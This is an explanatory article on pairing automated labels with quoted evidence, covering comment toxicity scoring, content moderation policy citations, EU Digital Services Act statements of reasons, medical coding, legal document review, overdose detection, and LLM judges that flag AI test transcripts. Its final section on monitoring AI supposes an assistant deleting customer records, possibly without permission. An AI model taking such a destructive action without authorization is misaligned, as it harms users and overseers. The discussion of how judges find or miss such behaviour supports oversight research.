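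Some services score parts of a text. Google's Perspective API, which publishers and platforms use to find toxic comments, can score each sentence of a comment and give its position. The service will close after 31 December 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. A high score for a sentence means that the sentence itself looks toxic, not that it contributed heavily to the score for the whole comment. Sentence scores would add little for the refund message, which is only one sentence long, but in a long complaint they could direct the employee to the right line.

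#### Quoting the policy

A model can quote the rule that a post breaks instead of the post's words that break it. In one part of their study, Majumdar and colleagues asked models for a label, a short justification and supporting excerpts from the policy.

Bluesky defines "threat" as content that promotes violence or harm towards others, including threats, incitement and advocacy of harm. Printing this definition beside the refund message reminds the employee what the label means. Quoting "I know where your office is" from the message supplies the evidence that it fits the definition. Showing both would let the employee compare them directly.

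Quoting a rule is more informative when several rules could apply. Suppose one model quotes the rule on threats for the refund message and another quotes the rule on privacy. The employee can see that the first model treated the remark as a hint about a visit and the second treated it as a disclosure of a location. Similarly, when Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 disagreed about whether posts were rude or acceptable, Gemma, which tended to choose "rude", more often cited the definition of rudeness, while Qwen more often cited exceptions.

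Majumdar and colleagues ranked the policy's 177 rules by how often each of the two models cited them, then compared the rankings. The correlation, where 1 means the same order, was 0.82 for posts the models labeled the same and 0.58 for posts they labeled differently. The rules the models cited were therefore consistent with their labels, although the models may have chosen the labels before the rules.

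The quotations were also repetitive. Each model cited only about half the rules, so a moderator would soon have seen most of the excerpts before. This may be one reason to expect that quoted rules would do little to help experienced staff. Snapchat's moderators were no faster when they saw the rule beside the post.

People didn't agree on which rule fitted best, either. Two members of the research team independently judged the cases on which Gemma and Qwen disagreed. Their agreement was 0.27 on which model made the better decision and 0.25 on which had the better support from the policy, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When one model called a post rude and the other called it acceptable, the two members agreed on the better support 60% of the time but on the better decision only 40% of the time, so a well-chosen rule can still leave a borderline case unsettled.

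No professional moderators took part, and the study didn't test whether quoted rules improve anyone's decisions. The team also reconstructed part of the policy, because Bluesky does not publish the rules its moderators follow. They combined Bluesky's public guidelines and label descriptions with details from other documents, some of which Claude Sonnet helped to write.

#### Explaining a decision to the user

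Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service that removes or restricts a user's post to give that user a "clear and specific statement of reasons". The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it and any use of automated tools. It must also name the law or contract term that the content breaks, explain why the content breaks it, and tell the user how to challenge the decision. The article does not require the service to mark the offending words.

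Suppose the refund customer had posted the message publicly and a platform had removed it. The customer knows what the message says and what they meant by it, but may not know the rule or how to appeal. A moderator usually knows the rule but needs the evidence before deciding. The label and the quoted rule therefore matter more to the customer than to an experienced moderator.

A one-sided highlight is also less harmful in a statement of reasons. The customer wants to know the case against them and can supply the other side, whereas a moderator who sees only one side may never look for the other. Faithfulness matters more to the customer, who might otherwise dispute the wrong point in the appeal. Under Article 20 of the Act, platforms may not decide such complaints by automated means alone, so the appeal should bring in a human reviewer, who needs the evidence again.

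### Codes with passages in medical and legal work

Medical coders read patients' records and assign standard codes for diagnoses and treatments, which hospitals use for billing and statistics. A wrong code can lead to a rejected insurance claim or an overcharge, and the coder may have to justify each code from the record, so coding software tends to show the source text with the code. Amazon's Comprehend Medical service returns the words that mention a condition, their position in the record, and a list of possible codes with confidence scores. It also tags negation, so "chest pain" in "denies chest pain" is marked as a condition the patient does not have. This form of tagged span keeps the meaning of "denies", which an ordinary highlight might leave out.

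If lawyers reviewing documents for a court case miss a relevant one, the court may penalise their client. If they hand over a confidential exchange between the client and a lawyer, they may be unable to undo the damage. Relativity's aiR for Review, a commercial tool, shows a prediction about relevance with a written reason, quotations from the document, and considerations that might count against the prediction. The lawyer can check the quotations, and the considerations give some protection against a persuasive reason for a wrong label. This design suits the work because the documents are long and the reviewer has to answer for the decision, but the design alone doesn't show how much time the quotations save or how many mistakes they prevent.

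The overdose project by Gupta and colleagues aims to help public health officials spot overdose deaths early. Official confirmation often takes months, but investigators' reports are available within days. A missed overdose delays the response, and a false alarm could send help to the wrong place. An existing rule-based system needs experts to record the relevant details by hand, while the new system extracts the supporting sentences automatically. The best version of the new system scored 0.831 on macro F1, compared with 0.721 for the rule-based system.

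Gupta and colleagues chose whole sentences over shorter phrases partly because an expert would have to read the full sentence anyway. Experts most often corrected the model by removing objects found at the scene that it had treated as evidence of past drug use, and by adding synonyms it had missed. With the experts' feedback, the extraction score for a history of benzodiazepine use rose from 0.26 to 0.52, but the score for injection equipment at the scene fell from 0.82 to 0.79.

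An expert might want to read the passage even when the classifier has already used it. In one case, the system correctly extracted sentences about a cut straw, a pill and some powder, along with the family's statement that the person did not use illicit drugs. It then wrongly predicted no overdose. An expert who saw only the label would have had no reason to question it, but one who read the sentences could have given the objects more weight than the family's denial.

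Gupta and colleagues expect that correcting extracted sentences will take experts much less time than reading each report from scratch. They did not measure the time difference, and they tested the feedback on past cases instead of in daily use.

### Quotations from AI transcripts

Researchers who test AI systems can generate transcripts, the records of what a system wrote and did, much faster than they can read them, so they use another model as a judge to pick out the ones worth reading. A false alarm wastes some of a researcher's time, but a miss can be more serious because a developer may release a system without knowing about a dangerous behaviour.

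In Petri, an open-source testing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, a judge scores each transcript for various kinds of worrying behaviour and cites passages from it, so a researcher can go straight to the relevant parts.

A quotation adds more when the label covers more text. Meta instructs Llama Guard 4 to assess only the last message in a conversation, and NVIDIA's model labels the user's message and the chatbot's response separately. Each of these labels already identifies one message, so it serves as a coarse highlight. But OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard can classify a full chat. If it returned "violation" for a chat of 200 messages, the researcher might have to read all of them to find out why, and a quotation with a message number would save most of that work.

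Quotations from transcripts are easy to misread because the meaning of a message can depend on something much earlier. Suppose a judge flags an AI assistant for writing "I have deleted the customer records". The user may have asked for the deletion 80 messages earlier, and reading a few messages on either side of the quotation would not reveal the request. A better display would quote both the action and the instruction that permitted it, or report that the judge had searched for an instruction and found none. A researcher could check a quoted instruction quickly, but would have to search the transcript to confirm that there was none.

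The judge also quotes only from the transcripts it flags. To estimate how many problems it misses, researchers have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts in full, without a label or highlighted passage to guide them.
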